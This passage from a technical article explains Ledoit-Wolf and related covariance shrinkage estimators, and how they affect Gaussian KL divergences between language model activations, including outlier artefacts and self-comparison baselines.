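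The sum in step 3 doesn't require $n$ separate $d$ by $d$ matrices. Expanding the square gives

$$\bar\beta^2 = \frac{1}{n^2 d}\sum_{k=1}^n |x_k|^4 - \frac{1}{n}\|S\|^2 ,$$

where $|x_k|$ is the length of the centred activation. This is cheap to compute, but the fourth power makes it sensitive to a few very long activations. For example, take 10,000 activations with 100 entries, and a spectrum for which the optimal intensity is 0.016. If one activation is 100 times as long as the others, $\hat\rho$ rises to about 1, and the estimator discards nearly all the information about correlations. It is therefore worth looking at the activation lengths before trusting an unexpectedly high intensity.

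Chen and colleagues give two alternatives for Gaussian data. The first, the Rao-Blackwell Ledoit-Wolf estimator, never has a higher expected loss than the original if the data are Gaussian. The second, *oracle approximating shrinkage* (OAS), starts with a guess for $\Sigma$, computes the intensity that would be optimal for that guess, updates the guess, and repeats. The limit has a closed formula that needs only $\mathrm{tr}(S)$ and $\mathrm{tr}(S^2)$.

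OAS is meant for very small samples, where the Ledoit-Wolf estimator has a weakness. With a single activation and a known mean, $x_1x_1^\top$ equals $S$, so the estimated error is zero and the estimator returns $S$ unchanged. (Chen and colleagues print the intensity in this case as 1, but the formula gives 0.) OAS returns the target, which is more sensible. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, OAS had the lowest loss of the three estimators when samples were scarce. *Extending the Oracle Approximating Shrinkage to General Distributions* (2026) develops a version of OAS for non-Gaussian data.

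OAS isn't always better than Ledoit-Wolf, even on Gaussian data. *Shrinkage covariance estimation*, an example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, fits Gaussians to 20 samples with 40 features and measures the likelihood of new samples under each fit. Ledoit-Wolf's shrinkage intensity was close to the best possible one, and OAS's was somewhat further away. Both did better than cross-validation, which tries many intensities on held-out parts of the data and takes much longer. The example uses a single random dataset, so it doesn't establish a general ranking.

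### What shrinkage does to the spectrum

Every direction is a principal direction of the identity matrix, so adding a multiple of it to $S$ leaves the principal directions of $S$ unchanged. Only the eigenvalues move:

$$\hat\lambda_i = \hat\rho\,\hat v + (1-\hat\rho)\,\lambda_i .$$

Shrinkage moves each sample eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ a fraction $\hat\rho$ of the way toward the average $\hat v$. Large eigenvalues fall, small ones rise, and the total variance stays the same. No shrunk eigenvalue is below $\hat\rho\hat v$, so the matrix is invertible whenever $\hat\rho$ is above zero, even with fewer samples than dimensions.

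Shrinkage counteracts the spreading of sample eigenvalues that comes from having few samples. Optimal shrinkage makes the eigenvalues *less* spread out than the true ones. Their expected squared spread is $(1-\rho^*)\alpha^2$, compared with $\alpha^2$ for the true eigenvalues. Ledoit and Wolf explain that this is because the sample's principal directions are also wrong. A direction that is slightly off mixes high-variance and low-variance directions, so the true variance along it is less extreme than the true eigenvalue.

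The table shows an example with Gaussian activations and $d = 100$. Half of the true variances are 1.8 and half are 0.2, so the average variance is 1 and $\alpha^2$ is 0.64. For each of three sample counts, the table gives the optimal intensity, the Frobenius loss before and after shrinkage, and the average estimated variance along directions with true variance 1.8 and 0.2.

| $n$ | Optimal $\rho$ | Loss of $S$ | Loss after shrinkage | Estimate where the truth is 1.8 | Estimate where the truth is 0.2 |
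|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.76 | 2.03 | 0.49 | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.102 | 0.088 | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.0102 | 0.0100 | 1.79 | 0.21 |

With 50 samples, shrinkage removes about three quarters of the loss. It also flattens most of the structure, reducing a ninefold difference in true variance to a ratio of about 1.5. With 10,000 samples, the estimator hardly changes $S$, and there is little loss left to remove.

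At $n = 50$, the sample has zero variance in at least half of the directions. The estimator gives each of those directions a variance of 0.76, which comes from the average variance and the intensity rather than from any observed variation in those directions. Their true variance averages about 0.6, according to a large-sample calculation. This average is well above 0.2, the value of half of the true variances, because the directions with zero sample variance aren't the true low-variance directions.

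The optimal shrinkage intensity depends as much on the unevenness of the spectrum as on the sample count. The eigenvalues of a language model's activation covariance fall off roughly as a power of their rank. Suppose that $d = 4096$ and the $i$-th eigenvalue is $1/i$. With 1,000 samples, the optimal intensity is about 0.05. If half the variances were 1.8 and half 0.2, as in the smaller example, the same $d$ and $n$ would give 0.86. A multiple of the identity is a poor approximation to a covariance with a steep spectrum, so it gets little weight even though $S$ has no inverse.

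In the steep case, the estimator gives the unobserved directions a variance of about 0.0001, less than half the smallest true eigenvalue of 0.00024. It can therefore overestimate the variance of unobserved directions for one spectrum and underestimate it for another. Errors this small hardly affect the Frobenius loss, but KL depends on variance ratios, so a shrinkage intensity that is optimal for Frobenius loss need not be optimal for KL.

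### What the theory assumes

The formula for $\rho^*$ holds for any sample size and needs only independent samples with finite fourth moments. (The fourth moment is the average of the fourth power.) The data don't have to be Gaussian. Replacing $\rho^*$ with the estimate $\hat\rho$ requires more, and Ledoit and Wolf justify it for large $n$ under three conditions:

- The ratio $d/n$ stays below some fixed limit as $n$ grows. It can be larger than 1, and $d$ can grow along with $n$.
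- The eighth moment of the activation's components along the principal directions, averaged over the components, stays bounded.
- Products of different components are nearly uncorrelated with one another on average. Gaussian data satisfy this, and so do elliptical distributions, a family that includes heavier-tailed relatives of the Gaussian.

Under these conditions, the loss with $\hat\rho$ approaches the loss with $\rho^*$. Ledoit and Wolf also prove that no other weighted combination of $S$ and the identity has a lower expected loss in the limit, even if its weights depend on the true covariance. Estimators outside this class, such as those that change each eigenvalue by a different rule, can have a lower expected loss.

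Activations from language models can violate these assumptions, as the steep spectrum above does. If we rescale it so that the average variance is 1, the largest eigenvalue grows almost in proportion to $d$, and the average eighth moment grows without limit. The formula for $\rho^*$ remains correct, but the proof that $\hat\rho$ approaches $\rho^*$ no longer applies.

Dependence between tokens is a more practical problem. Step 3 divides by $n$ as if all activations were independent, so it underestimates the error of $S$ when many of them come from the same text. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts of 500 tokens, the effective sample count for the variance was about a sixth of the token count, so the algorithm underestimates $\beta^2$ by a factor of about six. A small intensity is then also about six times too low.

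When the texts have equal length, a simple correction is to subtract the overall mean from each $x_k$, average $x_kx_k^\top$ within each text, and apply step 3 to these averages, with $n$ replaced by the number of texts. The texts are independent even if the tokens within a text aren't, so the scatter between the averages reflects the real error of $S$.

### The original simulations

Ledoit and Wolf also tested the estimator by simulation, because a proof for large $n$ doesn't show how well it works on a real sample. They drew Gaussian data with a diagonal true covariance, whose eigenvalues were log-normal with mean 1. In the central case there were 20 variables and 40 observations, and the spread $\alpha^2$ of the true eigenvalues was 0.5. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average loss was 0.5372 for the sample covariance and 0.2723 for the new estimator, which is 49.3% lower. The large-sample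 formula predicts 50%, because $d/n$ and $\alpha^2$ are both 0.5.

Ledoit and Wolf compared three earlier estimators on the same data. Haff's empirical Bayes estimator, which also combines $S$ with the identity but with weights that don't depend on the spread of the data, improved on $S$ by 4.7%. Two estimators that correct each eigenvalue separately improved on $S$ by 42.7% and 40.0%. As they acknowledge, these two were designed for a different loss, so a comparison by Frobenius loss favours the new estimator.

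Ledoit and Wolf then varied the ratio of variables to observations, the spread of the eigenvalues and the size of the problem, one at a time. The new estimator had a lower loss than $S$ in every setting. The gain grew as observations became scarcer and shrank as the true eigenvalues became more spread out, as the formula predicts. With fewer than about 20 observations, the two eigenvalue-correcting estimators were slightly to moderately better than the new one. Ledoit and Wolf also report that the results hardly changed in simulations with non-Gaussian data, but they give no numbers.

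These results support the large-sample theory at surprisingly small sizes. However, a spread of 0.5 is very small compared with that of the steep spectrum with $d = 4096$, where the same measure, $\alpha^2/v^2$, is about 84. For that spectrum, the same formula predicts that shrinkage reduces Frobenius loss by only about 5% with 1,000 samples.

### Rotations, rescaling and standardised activations

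If we rotate all activations by the same matrix $R$, the sample covariance becomes $RSR^\top$. The target stays the same because it is a multiple of the identity, and $\hat\rho$ stays the same because rotation preserves lengths. The new estimate is therefore $R\hat\Sigma R^\top$, the original estimate rotated. Multiplying every coordinate by a common factor $c$ also leaves $\hat\rho$ unchanged and multiplies the estimate by $c^2$.

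Rescaling individual coordinates changes the effect of shrinkage, because the target always gives every coordinate the same variance. For example, if two coordinates have variances 100 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, their average variance is 50.5, and shrinkage with a fixed intensity of 0.1 changes the variances to 95.05 and 5.95. The second coordinate's variance increases almost sixfold, and the correlation falls to 0.19.

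If we standardise first, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, both variances are 1 and so is their average. Shrinkage then leaves the variances unchanged and reduces the correlation from 0.5 to 0.45. Converting back to the original units gives variances of 100 and 1 again. In practice, standardising usually also raises the intensity $\hat\rho$, because it brings the covariance closer to the target.

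Once the covariances are shrunk, the Gaussian KL between two models is no longer independent of how each coordinate is scaled. Multiplying coordinate 300 by a thousand in both models, for example, changes the shrinkage target and intensity, and therefore the divergence.

Standardising makes sense when a few coordinates have much larger variances than the rest, since they would otherwise dominate the average variance toward which shrinkage pulls all the others. But the estimator is then no longer invariant to rotation, because standard deviations depend on the choice of axes. Both models also need to be scaled by the same factors. Reports of a divergence should therefore state the scaling as well as the shrinkage method.

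### Use on network features

Researchers have applied the estimator to activations for several years, mostly for tasks other than comparing two models. Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021), in *Newer is not always better*, used it to correct the H-score, which is meant to predict how well a pretrained network's features work on a new classification task. The H-score is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_f^{-1}\Sigma_z)$, where $\Sigma_f$ is the covariance of the features and $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance of their class averages. Like the trace term of Gaussian KL, it multiplies one covariance by the inverse of another, so it has the same errors. On artificial data with 1,000 features, the small-sample H-score was about 75 times its value on a million samples.

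Their main test used image networks and 50 small tasks, each with 5 classes and 50 training images per class. For each task, they compared the score with the network's accuracy after fine-tuning. When they retrained only the final layer of ResNet50 on classes from the CIFAR-100 image collection, shrinkage raised the correlation from 0.03 to 0.87. For another network, VGG19, it raised the correlation from $-0.14$ to 0.81. On much larger tasks, the original score already had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95, and shrinkage raised them only to 0.97 and 0.98.

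Shrinkage reduces the noise in each covariance estimate, but it doesn't make scores from feature spaces of different dimensions comparable. When Ibrahim and colleagues used the score to choose among nine networks with different feature dimensions, the correlation on CIFAR-100 was 0.02 even after shrinkage. It reached 0.86 only when they also projected all features onto 128 random dimensions.

Shrinkage is also commonly used in detecting unusual inputs. Detectors usually measure the Mahalanobis distance from a new activation to the average of each known class, which again requires an inverse covariance. In *MM++*, Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026) scaled the activation vectors from two layers of an image network to length 1 each, then joined them. They compared shrinkage with the pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions without sample variance. On corrupted images, shrinkage raised AUROC,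 the probability that the detector ranks a random unusual input as more unusual than a random ordinary one, from 76.1% to 84.4%. Their covariance pools training images from all classes, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from correcting for a shortage of samples.

Other detectors from 2026 also use shrinkage but prepare the features differently. *SABRE* (2026) applies a similar shrinkage formula to image embeddings scaled to length 1, and adds $10^{-6}$ to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) standardises its 77 features first. *VMEM-φ* (Rana, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) standardises one group of features from a spiking network, whose units communicate in pulses. Because the estimator depends on coordinate scale, the shrinkage target means something different in each detector.

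Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) provide the clearest evidence on how much the exact intensity matters, in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to recognise what chatbot users want, using five examples of each kind of request, and tested whether it could flag requests of an unknown kind. Each activation vector had 768 entries. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over 20 runs, for four ways of estimating the covariance.

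| Dataset | Samples | Pseudo-inverse of $S$ | Ledoit-Wolf | Fixed intensity of 0.1 | Variances only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, coarse labels | 15 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.4 |

With few samples, all three alternatives did far better than the pseudo-inverse, and the differences among them were smaller than the variation between runs. With ten examples per request type, CLINC150 had 1,500 samples, and the advantage of Ledoit-Wolf disappeared (96.0 against 96.1). Giving the unobserved directions some positive variance was important for this task, but the estimated shrinkage intensity worked no better than a fixed guess.

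Shrinkage also made up only partly for the missing data. In a separate experiment on ROSTD, Talur and colleagues kept the models trained on five examples per request type but computed the covariance from about 30,000 activations. AUROC rose to 98.9%, so shrinkage with 60 samples had closed roughly two thirds of the gap.

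## Why a good covariance estimate can still give a poor divergence

Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage minimises Frobenius loss, but a Gaussian divergence penalises different errors. Frobenius loss sums squared absolute errors, so the largest variances dominate it. KL depends on the inverse covariance and the log-determinant, where only the ratio of estimated to true variance matters. The smallest variances therefore affect KL as much as the largest, and they are harder to estimate.

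Suppose the true variances along two directions are 10,000 and 0.01. Overestimating the larger variance by 1% adds 10,000 to the squared Frobenius error, but only 0.000025 nats to the KL from the true Gaussian to the fitted one. Estimating the smaller one as 0.001 adds less than 0.0001 to the squared error, but 3.35 nats to the KL. Bongiorno and Lamrani (2024), in *Quantifying the Information Lost in Optimal Covariance Matrix Cleaning*, point out that KL can be infinite while the Frobenius error is finite, as happens when the sample covariance has no inverse.

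### The best eigenvalues depend on the loss

An estimator is called *rotation-equivariant* if rotating the data rotates the estimate in the same way. Such estimators keep the sample's principal directions $u_i$ and replace each sample eigenvalue with a new value $e_i$. Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear Shrinkage Estimation of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, show that the best choice for Frobenius loss is

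$$e_i = u_i^\top\Sigma u_i ,$$

the true variance along the sample direction. For zero-mean Gaussians, the KL from the true distribution to the fitted one is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{true}\,\|\,\text{fitted}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\frac{u_i^\top\Sigma u_i}{e_i} + \ln e_i\right) + \text{constant},$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives the same $e_i$. In the opposite order, which is half of Stein's loss, the best value is $e_i = 1/(u_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}u_i)$. This is never larger than $u_i^\top\Sigma u_i$, and it can be much smaller.

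*Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model* (Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone, 2013) derives the best eigenvalues for each of 26 losses, 18 of them in closed form. The model has a few large true variances, called spikes, and the same variance in every other direction. The table applies the paper's formulas to one spike of 10, with all other variances equal to 1 and as many samples as dimensions. The sample eigenvalue for this spike is about 11.1.

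| Loss to minimise | Best estimate for the spike |
|---|---|
| Largest error in any direction | 10 |
| Frobenius loss | 9 |
| KL(true‖fitted) | 9 |
| Sum of both KL orders | 6.7 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 6.3 |
| KL(fitted‖true), or Stein's loss | 5 |

The disagreement arises because the sample direction is tilted about 19 degrees from the true one. A fit with variance 10 along the tilted direction assigns too much variance to directions where the true variance is only 1, and Stein's loss penalises this heavily.

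Of the 26 losses, Frobenius loss and KL(true‖fitted) have the same optimal eigenvalues, so minimising Frobenius loss also suits this KL if we can set each eigenvalue separately. Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage can't do this because it applies one intensity to the whole spectrum. Frobenius loss favours the intensity that suits the largest eigenvalues, even if it is far from the best one for the small eigenvalues.

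There is a case in which one intensity is enough. Bongiorno and Lamrani study true covariances drawn from the inverse Wishart distribution, a standard family of random matrices for which linear shrinkage is the best rotation-equivariant estimator. Let $q$ be the number of dimensions per sample and $p$ the variance of the true eigenvalues when their mean is 1. In high dimension, the expected KL(true‖fitted) per dimension is

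$$\frac{1-q}{2q}\ln\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{1}{2(1-q)} - 1 \quad\text{for } S, \qquad \frac{pq}{4p+4q+pq} \quad\text{after shrinkage}.$$

Shrinkage can reduce the KL by a much larger percentage than it reduces the expected Frobenius loss. With $q = 0.5$ and $p = 10$, it lowers the expected Frobenius loss by 5% and the KL by 69%, from 0.347 to 0.106 nats per dimension.

The formula for $S$ holds for any true covariance. The formula after shrinkage is a conjecture. Bongiorno and Lamrani simulated 5,000 matrices with 1,000 dimensions, repeated each setting 500 times, and used a genetic algorithm to search for an expression that fitted the results. For this family the expected KL can also be derived directly, because the shrunk estimate is the average of the true covariance given the data. The result is

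$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{-\ln(1-Q)}{Q} - 1\right],\qquad Q = \frac{pq}{p+q+pq},$$

which gives 0.104 instead of 0.106 in the example. The conjecture is therefore a close approximation rather than an exact formula.

Even with this optimal estimator, the error of 0.104 nats per dimension adds up to about 425 nats between the true Gaussian and the fitted one at $d = 4096$. This will hide a real difference of 10 nats between the two models unless most of the error cancels, as it can when both are run on the same texts.

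### How an outlier creates a difference of 310 nats

A few coordinates of a language model's activations can have far larger values than the rest. To see what Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage does to such activations, suppose they are Gaussian with dimension $d = 4096$ and we have $n = 2{,}000$ samples. In model A, one coordinate has variance 1,000,000, the other 4,095 have variance 1, and there are no correlations. Because there are fewer samples than dimensions, 2,097 directions have zero sample variance. We call these the unseen directions, and their true variance is about 1.

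When one variance $V$ is far larger than the sum of all the others, the optimal shrinkage intensity is about $2/n$, whatever the value of $V$. The average variance is about $V/d$. Each unseen direction therefore gets an estimated variance of about

$$\rho\,v \approx \frac{2V}{nd}.$$

This value is the floor of the shrunk spectrum. For model A, $\rho$ is about 0.001 and the floor is about 0.25, a quarter of the true variance. The outlier sets this floor, although it has almost nothing to do with the directions the floor is added to.

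Underestimating the variances in all 2,097 unseen directions barely affects the Frobenius loss. It adds about 1,200 to the summed squared error, while the sampling error in the outlier's variance alone adds about a billion. In KL(true‖fitted), however, the unseen directions contribute about 1,740 nats.

Suppose that model B is identical except that its outlier has half the variance. The true KL(A‖B) is 0.15 nats. But halving $V$ also halves the floor, to about 0.12. If the unseen directions coincide in both models, each contributes 0.149 nats, and together they add about 310 nats to the estimate.

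| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier variance | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Average variance | 245 | 123 |
| Optimal intensity | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Estimated variance in unseen directions | 0.246 | 0.124 |
| True variance in unseen directions | about 1 | about 1 |

The assumption that the unseen directions coincide is realistic for similar models run on the same texts. For example, if model B's activations are exactly model A's with the outlier coordinate scaled down, the two samples share all but one of their unseen directions. Moment-matched JS also rises, by about 60 nats, and the true JS between the fitted Gaussians nearly reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$.

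The shape of the outlier's distribution can have the same effect as its variance. For non-Gaussian outliers, the 2 in the floor formula becomes $\kappa - 1$, where $\kappa$ is the outlier's fourth moment divided by its squared variance. A Gaussian has $\kappa = 3$. If fine-tuning raised $\kappa$ from 3 to 5 without changing any variance, the floor would double.

When the two samples come from separate texts, their unseen directions no longer coincide, and the error is much larger. A large-sample calculation gives an expected KL of about 4,100 nats even when both samples come from model A, because each fitted Gaussian has a variance of only 0.25 in thousands of directions where the other sample varies more.

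The same mechanism can hide a real difference. Suppose we leave the outlier unchanged and double the other 4,095 variances in model B. The true KL(B‖A) is 628 nats, about half of it in the unseen directions. The outlier still determines the floor, so both models get an estimated variance of about 0.25 in those directions, which therefore contribute almost nothing to the measured divergence.

Standardising the coordinates with model A's standard deviations removes the outlier's influence on the floor, but it also makes all of model A's variances 1. The best shrinkage intensity is then 1 for model A and almost 1 for model B, so shrinkage erases the difference between the outliers and the KL is practically zero instead of 0.15. Real activations have correlations and are less extreme than this example, but the divergence can still depend strongly on the scaling.

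### Changing how the intensity is chosen

Oracle approximating shrinkage (OAS) also minimises Frobenius loss and shrinks toward the average variance, so it doesn't solve the outlier problem. Its intensity for models A and B is again about 0.001, and it produces the same spurious difference.

We can target KL more directly by choosing the shrinkage intensity that gives held-out activations the highest likelihood, because the average log-likelihood of new activations equals a constant minus KL(true‖fitted). In the outlier example, this intensity is about 0.0035 for model A and 0.007 for model B. The floor is then about 0.86 for both models, and the artefact disappears.

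The two floors need to be close, because a 10% gap between them adds about 5 nats over 2,097 shared directions. Even the spacing of the candidate intensities therefore matters. The held-out activations should come from different texts, since tokens from the same text are not independent. The method also needs enough data. This same cross-validation did worse than Ledoit-Wolf in scikit-learn's small example.

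The simplest fix is to add the same multiple of the identity to both sample covariances. Unseen directions that the models share then contribute exactly zero. This prevents spurious differences in those directions, but it assumes that the models don't differ there. The size of the added variance still affects the result. For example, if the added variance is 0.25 and the true variance is 1, a mean shift along an unseen direction counts four times too much.

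Changing the shrinkage target is another option. *Nonparametric Stein-type Shrinkage Covariance Matrix Estimators in High-Dimensional Settings* (2014) discusses linear shrinkage toward targets other than a multiple of the identity. A diagonal target, which keeps each coordinate's own variance, would stop the outlier from setting the variance of every other coordinate. But the estimator would no longer be rotation-equivariant, and one shrinkage intensity would still have to suit all the correlations.

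### Shrinking each eigenvalue separately

Nonlinear shrinkage gives every sample eigenvalue its own intensity. Ledoit and Wolf developed it because linear shrinkage barely improves on $S$ when the true eigenvalues are widely spread or samples are plentiful. The method aims for $u_i^\top\Sigma u_i$, the best value for both Frobenius loss and KL(true‖fitted). This value depends on the unknown $\Sigma$, but in high dimension a formula by Ledoit and Péché approximates it from the distribution of sample eigenvalues alone:

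$$e_i \approx \frac{\lambda_i}{\left|1-\gamma-\gamma\lambda_i\,m(\lambda_i)\right|^2}, \qquad \gamma = d/n < 1 .$$

Here $m(\lambda_i)$ is a complex number that describes how the other sample eigenvalues are distributed around $\lambda_i$. It is the limit of the average of $1/(\lambda_j - z)$ as $z$ approaches $\lambda_i$ from the upper half of the complex plane. If every true variance is 1, the denominator equals $\lambda_i$, so the formula moves every eigenvalue to 1.

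In simulations, Ledoit and Wolf found that nonlinear shrinkage improves substantially on the sample covariance in as few as 30 dimensions. Linear shrinkage did better than nonlinear shrinkage only when it was already nearly optimal, and then by a very small margin. They also found that shrinking the inverse eigenvalues directly gives a markedly better estimate of the inverse covariance than inverting the shrunk covariance.

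The 2012 method requires more samples than dimensions. *Spectrum Estimation* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2013) extends it to fewer samples by numerically searching for the true spectrum that best explains the sample eigenvalues. This method is harder to program than linear shrinkage and assumes that the true eigenvalues stay within fixed limits as $d$ grows. *Analytical Nonlinear Shrinkage of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2017) replaces the search with an explicit formula. Most of the remaining computation is an eigendecomposition of each covariance, which is feasible at $d = 4096$. *Quadratic shrinkage for large covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2022) gives another explicit formula, which shrinks the inverse eigenvalues and also works when $d$ exceeds $n$.

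*Hierarchical Bayesian Estimation of Covariance Matrices* (Yekutieli, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if $n$ is at most $d-2$ and the mean is known, every rotation-equivariant estimator gives all the unseen directions the same variance. Nonlinear shrinkage is one of these estimators, so it can only choose that shared value better. In the outlier example, the ideal value is about 1 for both models, and using it would remove the spurious 310 nats. But real activations have a steep spectrum, so one value has to stand for true variances that may differ by orders of magnitude.

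The spiked-model formulas of Donoho and colleagues avoid the outlier problem by estimating the common variance from the median sample eigenvalue instead of the mean, since a few outliers hardly affect the median. The formulas take only a few lines of code, but they require at least as many samples as dimensions. They also set every eigenvalue within the range expected from noise to one value. A language model's spectrum falls off gradually, so this could erase real variation in the low-variance directions.

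### Optimising for Stein's loss

Ledoit and Wolf (2018) designed a nonlinear estimator for KL(fitted‖true) in *Optimal estimation of a large-dimensional covariance matrix under Stein's loss*. Charles Stein proposed one in 1975, but it assumes Gaussian data and more samples than dimensions, and it can give negative eigenvalues that need a further correction. The new estimator has none of these limitations. The proofs assume a finite twelfth moment, although the earlier simulations suggest a finite fourth moment is enough.

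The paper also covers a largest eigenvalue that grows in proportion to $d$, which resembles the outlier example. In simulations, the estimator did better than Stein's and performed well even when the smallest eigenvalue approached zero or the largest grew without limit. However, *On the orthogonally equivariant estimators of a covariance matrix* (2024), a reply to the paper, disputes the estimator's theoretical advantage over Stein's. It argues that the two are equivalent in the large-dimensional limit when samples outnumber dimensions, though the newer one may do better in practice.

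Yekutieli and colleagues use a Bayesian method that learns the distribution of the true eigenvalues from the data. Under several losses, including Frobenius and Stein's, their estimator came close to the lowest error that any rotation-equivariant estimator could reach given the true eigenvalues. It also did better than commonly used estimators, particularly when $d/n$ was large. On monthly returns of 49 US industry portfolios, it gave the highest likelihood on new data. That is encouraging for KL, but language model activations have far more than 49 dimensions. The method also repeatedly samples whole random matrices, which would take a lot of computation at $d = 4096$.

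Stein's loss isn't always the right choice for comparing two models. If A and B are really the same, an error in A's covariance enters KL(A‖B) as KL(fitted‖true), while an error in B's enters as KL(true‖fitted). A Stein-optimal estimate is therefore best for A and a Frobenius-optimal one for B. But using different estimators would create a difference between identical samples, so it is safer to use the same one for both, even though it can't be optimal for both.

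### Estimating fewer numbers

Diagonal covariances give 0.15 nats in the outlier example because the coordinates are uncorrelated and the shared texts cancel the noise. However, they ignore any change in the correlations.

Using one pooled covariance for both models assumes that their covariances are equal. We centre each model's activations on their own mean, average the two sample covariances, and use the result for both Gaussians. The trace and log-determinant terms of KL then cancel, leaving only the mean term. This makes KL symmetric, and the separate floors can no longer create a difference. But the divergence in the outlier example becomes zero, because only the variance changed there.

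Pooling doubles the number of activations but may add little information. If two similar models read the same texts, their activations are nearly identical, so the pooled covariance may have almost as many unseen directions as before, in which case it still needs shrinkage.

The table compares the methods on the outlier example with shared texts. The values for held-out likelihood and nonlinear shrinkage assume that these methods find the ideal floor in both models.

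| Method | Main assumption | Cost | KL(A‖B), true value 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledoit-Wolf or OAS | One intensity suits every direction | Low | Over 310 |
| Held-out likelihood | One intensity suits every direction | Several fits per model | About 0.15 |
| Nonlinear shrinkage | $d$ and $n$ are both large | One eigendecomposition per model, or more | About 0.15 |
| Leading principal components | Differences lie where variance is high | One eigendecomposition | About 0.15 |
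| Diagonal covariances | Correlations don't change | Very low | 0.15 |
| One pooled covariance | The covariances are equal | Low | 0 |

### What projection discards

Projecting onto the $k$ leading principal components reduces the covariance to a $k$ by $k$ matrix. If $k$ is far below $n$, this matrix is usually invertible without shrinkage. Projection works well in the outlier example because the outlier is the first component. How much of the full KL it misses depends on where the components come from.

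People often compute the components from the base model alone, which gives every fine-tuned model the same coordinates but discards directions along which the base model's activations vary little. If fine-tuning raises the variance along such a direction from 0.01 to 1, the full KL(tuned‖base) rises by 47 nats, but the projected KL may not change. Components from the tuned model are more likely to include the new direction, but they can miss one that fine-tuning has suppressed. Comparing two tuned models using the components of one favours the directions along which that model's activations vary most, so the result can depend on which model supplies the components.

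Keeping the leading components of both models reduces this bias. Computing the components from the pooled activations also treats the models equally, provided that each contributes the same number of activations. Both choices still select directions for their high variance, so neither helps with a small mean shift in a direction where both models have low variance. One check is to measure how much of the mean difference lies outside the retained components.

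A subtler error comes from using the same activations to choose the components and to measure the variance along them. As Ledoit and Wolf note in *Spectrum Estimation*, the variance a sample component explains in the population, which is again $u_i^\top\Sigma u_i$, equals neither its sample eigenvalue nor the corresponding true one. In the earlier example of a spike of 10, the sample eigenvalue is 11.1, but new activations from the same model have a variance of only 9 along that component.

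Small discrepancies like this can add up. Suppose every true variance is 1 and $n = d = 4096$. The 50 largest sample eigenvalues then average about 3.8. If we fit the base Gaussian to the activations used to choose these 50 components, and the other Gaussian to new activations from the same model, the KL from the new fit to the base fit is about 15 nats. Choosing the components on one set of texts and estimating both covariances on another removes this error but leaves fewer activations for each step.

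## Testing a measured divergence against chance

A divergence of 50 nats between two models may be strong evidence of a difference, or it may be noise. For Gaussian data and unshrunk covariances, the divergence expected when there is no difference depends only on $d$ and $n$. With shrinkage, it also depends on the spectrum and the shrinkage intensity $\rho$, and has no simple formula. For example, for two samples of 2,000 activations each from the same Gaussian with $d = 4096$, the expected KL after Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage is about 2 nats if all variances are equal, but about 4,100 nats if one coordinate has a variance of 1,000,000 and the rest have a variance of 1.

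Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call similarity scores "uninterpretable without a baseline". They studied earlier evidence that more capable language models have activations more like those of vision models. Scores from linear CKA, a common similarity measure, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability, but this fell to 0.45 once they corrected for the similarity that wide and deep models show by chance.

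### A difference that comes from shrinkage alone

Suppose two models have the same covariance, with $d = 100$. Half the variances are 1.8 and half are 0.2. We shrink the covariance with $\rho = 0.1$ for model A and $\rho = 0.3$ for model B. The average variance is 1, so the variances become 1.72 and 0.28 for A, and 1.56 and 0.44 for B.

KL(A‖B) is now 2.3 nats and KL(B‖A) is 3.1 nats, although the models don't differ. Nearly all of each divergence comes from the 50 low-variance directions. Moment-matched JS is 0.66 nats, close to the upper limit of true JS. With the same pattern of variances at $d = 4096$, KL(A‖B) would be 96 nats.

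Unequal sample counts produce such gaps in shrinkage intensity. For Gaussian data with this covariance, the optimal intensity is about 0.1 with 1,430 activations and about 0.3 with 370. Using the same number of activations for both models removes this cause, but the intensities can still differ, for example if one model has heavier-tailed outliers. It is therefore worth checking both intensities before interpreting the divergence.

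### Comparing a model with itself

The simplest baseline is the divergence between two halves of one model's data:

1. Run the model on $2n$ texts, where $n$ here is the number of texts per model in the real comparison.
2. Split the texts at random into two halves, keeping all tokens of a text together.
3. Fit a Gaussian to each half with its own shrinkage intensity, and compute the divergence.
4. Repeat with other random splits, and then do the same for the second model.

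The divergence between one model's activations on two halves of the texts shows what to expect when two samples on separate texts come from the same distribution. The fair comparison with this baseline is the divergence between model A on one half and model B on the other. The spread across different splits is only a rough guide to the noise, because the splits reuse the same texts.

Each half must be as large as the samples in the real comparison. At $d = 4096$, reducing each sample from 100,000 to 50,000 independent activations raises the expected unshrunk KL from 88 to 183 nats, so a baseline from halves of the original data would be about twice as high as it should be.

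Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) used this baseline for the Fréchet distance, another distance between fitted Gaussians, in *HistoFID*, a preprint from a company that sells image compression for pathology. Using six image networks, they compared two halves of one collection of tissue images, of 25,000 images each. The distances ranged from 5.9 to 175.2, and ranking the networks by distance didn't match ranking them by hidden dimension. They then divided each network's other distances by its baseline. The distance between two different image collections was 7 to 17 times the baseline, so the difference was detectable with all six networks.

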